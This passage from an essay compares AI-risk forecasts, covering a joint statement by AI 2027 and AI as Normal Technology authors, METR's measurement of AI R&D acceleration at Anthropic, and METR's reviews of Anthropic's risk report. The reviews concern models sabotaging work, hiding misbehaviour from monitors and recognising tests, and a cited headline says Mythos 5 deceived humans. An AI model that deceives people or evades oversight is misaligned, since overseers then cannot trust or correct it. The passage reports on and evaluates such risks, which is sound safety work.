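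Carlini then drafted a statement of what both sides believed, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented them. Rogers had recommended much the same role for a third party in a quarrel. Asterisk published the result in November 2025 as Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Among its 11 points of agreement are these:

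- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, but strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.
- AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail at errands such as booking a flight.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and today's AI should not control critical systems.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models.
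- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

They got this far partly by defining "strong AGI", a term people use in many ways. The statement defines it as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. With that definition, Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan could accept that strong AGI would upend the world without accepting that it was coming soon.

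The remaining disagreement is about whether AI can reach strong AGI by improving itself. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress however good the automated researchers were.

Both sides now had a claim to investigate, but no early test for it. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved this kind of self-improvement, and that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. These are real concessions, but if the other camp is right, the evidence could arrive too late to be much use. One reader asked what each side would need to see in the next two or three years. Another described a middle case in which AI does 60 to 70 percent of research tasks while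 people still supply the new ideas, and asked whether that would still be normal. The statement gives no answer, though its authors were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures.

Relevant evidence came a year later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own help and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but not decisively, because a doubling is far from an explosion and they had always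 argued that benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a job.

The report also casts doubt on the two camps' shared expectation that research would speed up before strong AGI "but not dramatically so". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The camps had also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029, but by 2026 Christiano was treating mathematics in his lectures as a field that AI had already automated. Finding common ground helped the camps see where they didn't need to argue, but they could still both be wrong about what they agreed on.

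Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has changed his forecast twice. His median date for strong AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and 2030 by the time of the joint statement. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he says "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones also reports that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds, but quotes another who thought METR's report "is missing too much". That complaint is fair, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. On the other side, Kapoor and Narayanan don't appear to have announced any change. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had warned that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

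### One verdict, two sets of reasons

In METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, the two organisations began by agreeing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed whether the company's models might sabotage its work or otherwise cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

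The report divides its argument into eight numbered claims, which makes it easier to question than most arguments about AI risk. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around checks on their behaviour. Two others are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably prevent most kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

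In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

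A reader who saw only the word "low" would miss all of this. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be dangerously misaligned, the safeguards to miss it, and the model to be capable enough to succeed. With invented figures, a company and a reviewer could reach the same total like this:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerously misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| If so, the safeguards miss it | 20% | 50% |
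| If they do, the model is capable enough to succeed | 50% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Suppose the next model is clearly more capable, and the company and the reviewer both put the last of the three chances at 50 percent. If nothing else changes, the company's estimate stays at 0.2 percent and the reviewer's rises to 5 percent. Although they agree about today's model, their estimates for the next one differ by a factor of 25. They can discover this by asking each other, "Which of your reasons would have to fail before you stopped calling the risk low?"

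The disagreement is less clear-cut than that, because Anthropic also relies on limits to what its models can do. Claim 1 is about an ability, and much of the rest depends on it. Anthropic hasn't seen the worst kinds of misbehaviour, which is good evidence that they aren't there if models can't hide them, but much weaker evidence if models become good at hiding. Several claims would then weaken together. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. So METR and Anthropic both rely on the models' limits, but METR thinks less of the safety argument would remain without them.

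That objection is more precise than "the report is too optimistic" because it concerns particular premises. Anthropic can test some of them by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether staff who don't know about the training find the problem. Anthropic has already learned something from deliberately harmful training, but took it to show only that hidden misalignment of the most serious kind was "somewhat unlikely". A test on today's models would have to be repeated as they improve, since METR worries about what happens when models are better at hiding.

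Anthropic commented on the October review before publication, and Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and clarity but kept their conclusions. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly. An earlier exchange had more visible results. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

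In November METR again agreed with a verdict of "low" but disputed the basis for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that month to METR's work on research speed, saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

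### Who took part, and who can check

The sceptics in the 2023 study ended up with the most usable objection. They distrusted long theoretical arguments, and the study turned that distrust into a question about abilities that METR could look for. The joint statement made Kapoor and Narayanan's doubt about self-improvement clear but included no date or number to watch. METR's objection to the risk report is the most specific, but outsiders can't check much of it because the evidence belongs to Anthropic.

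In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra describes this as a general problem and argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The October reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report to work from, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Mother Jones points out that such access still depends on company policy, so a company can decide who learns enough to make a precise objection.

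The institute chose its participants partly for being collaborative. It picked sceptics who had explained their forecasts well in the tournament, and found concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. No concerned participant started with a forecast above 65 percent, so nobody was as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. People who think the question is silly had little reason to spend 80 hours on it. The joint statement likewise came from people who were already talking at conferences and were willing to sign something together.

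This selection matters because patient, well-informed and cooperative people are the most likely to converge, so it is striking that the 22 forecasters hardly did. A few willing authors found 11 things to agree on, which is less surprising and only weak evidence that angrier opponents could do the same.
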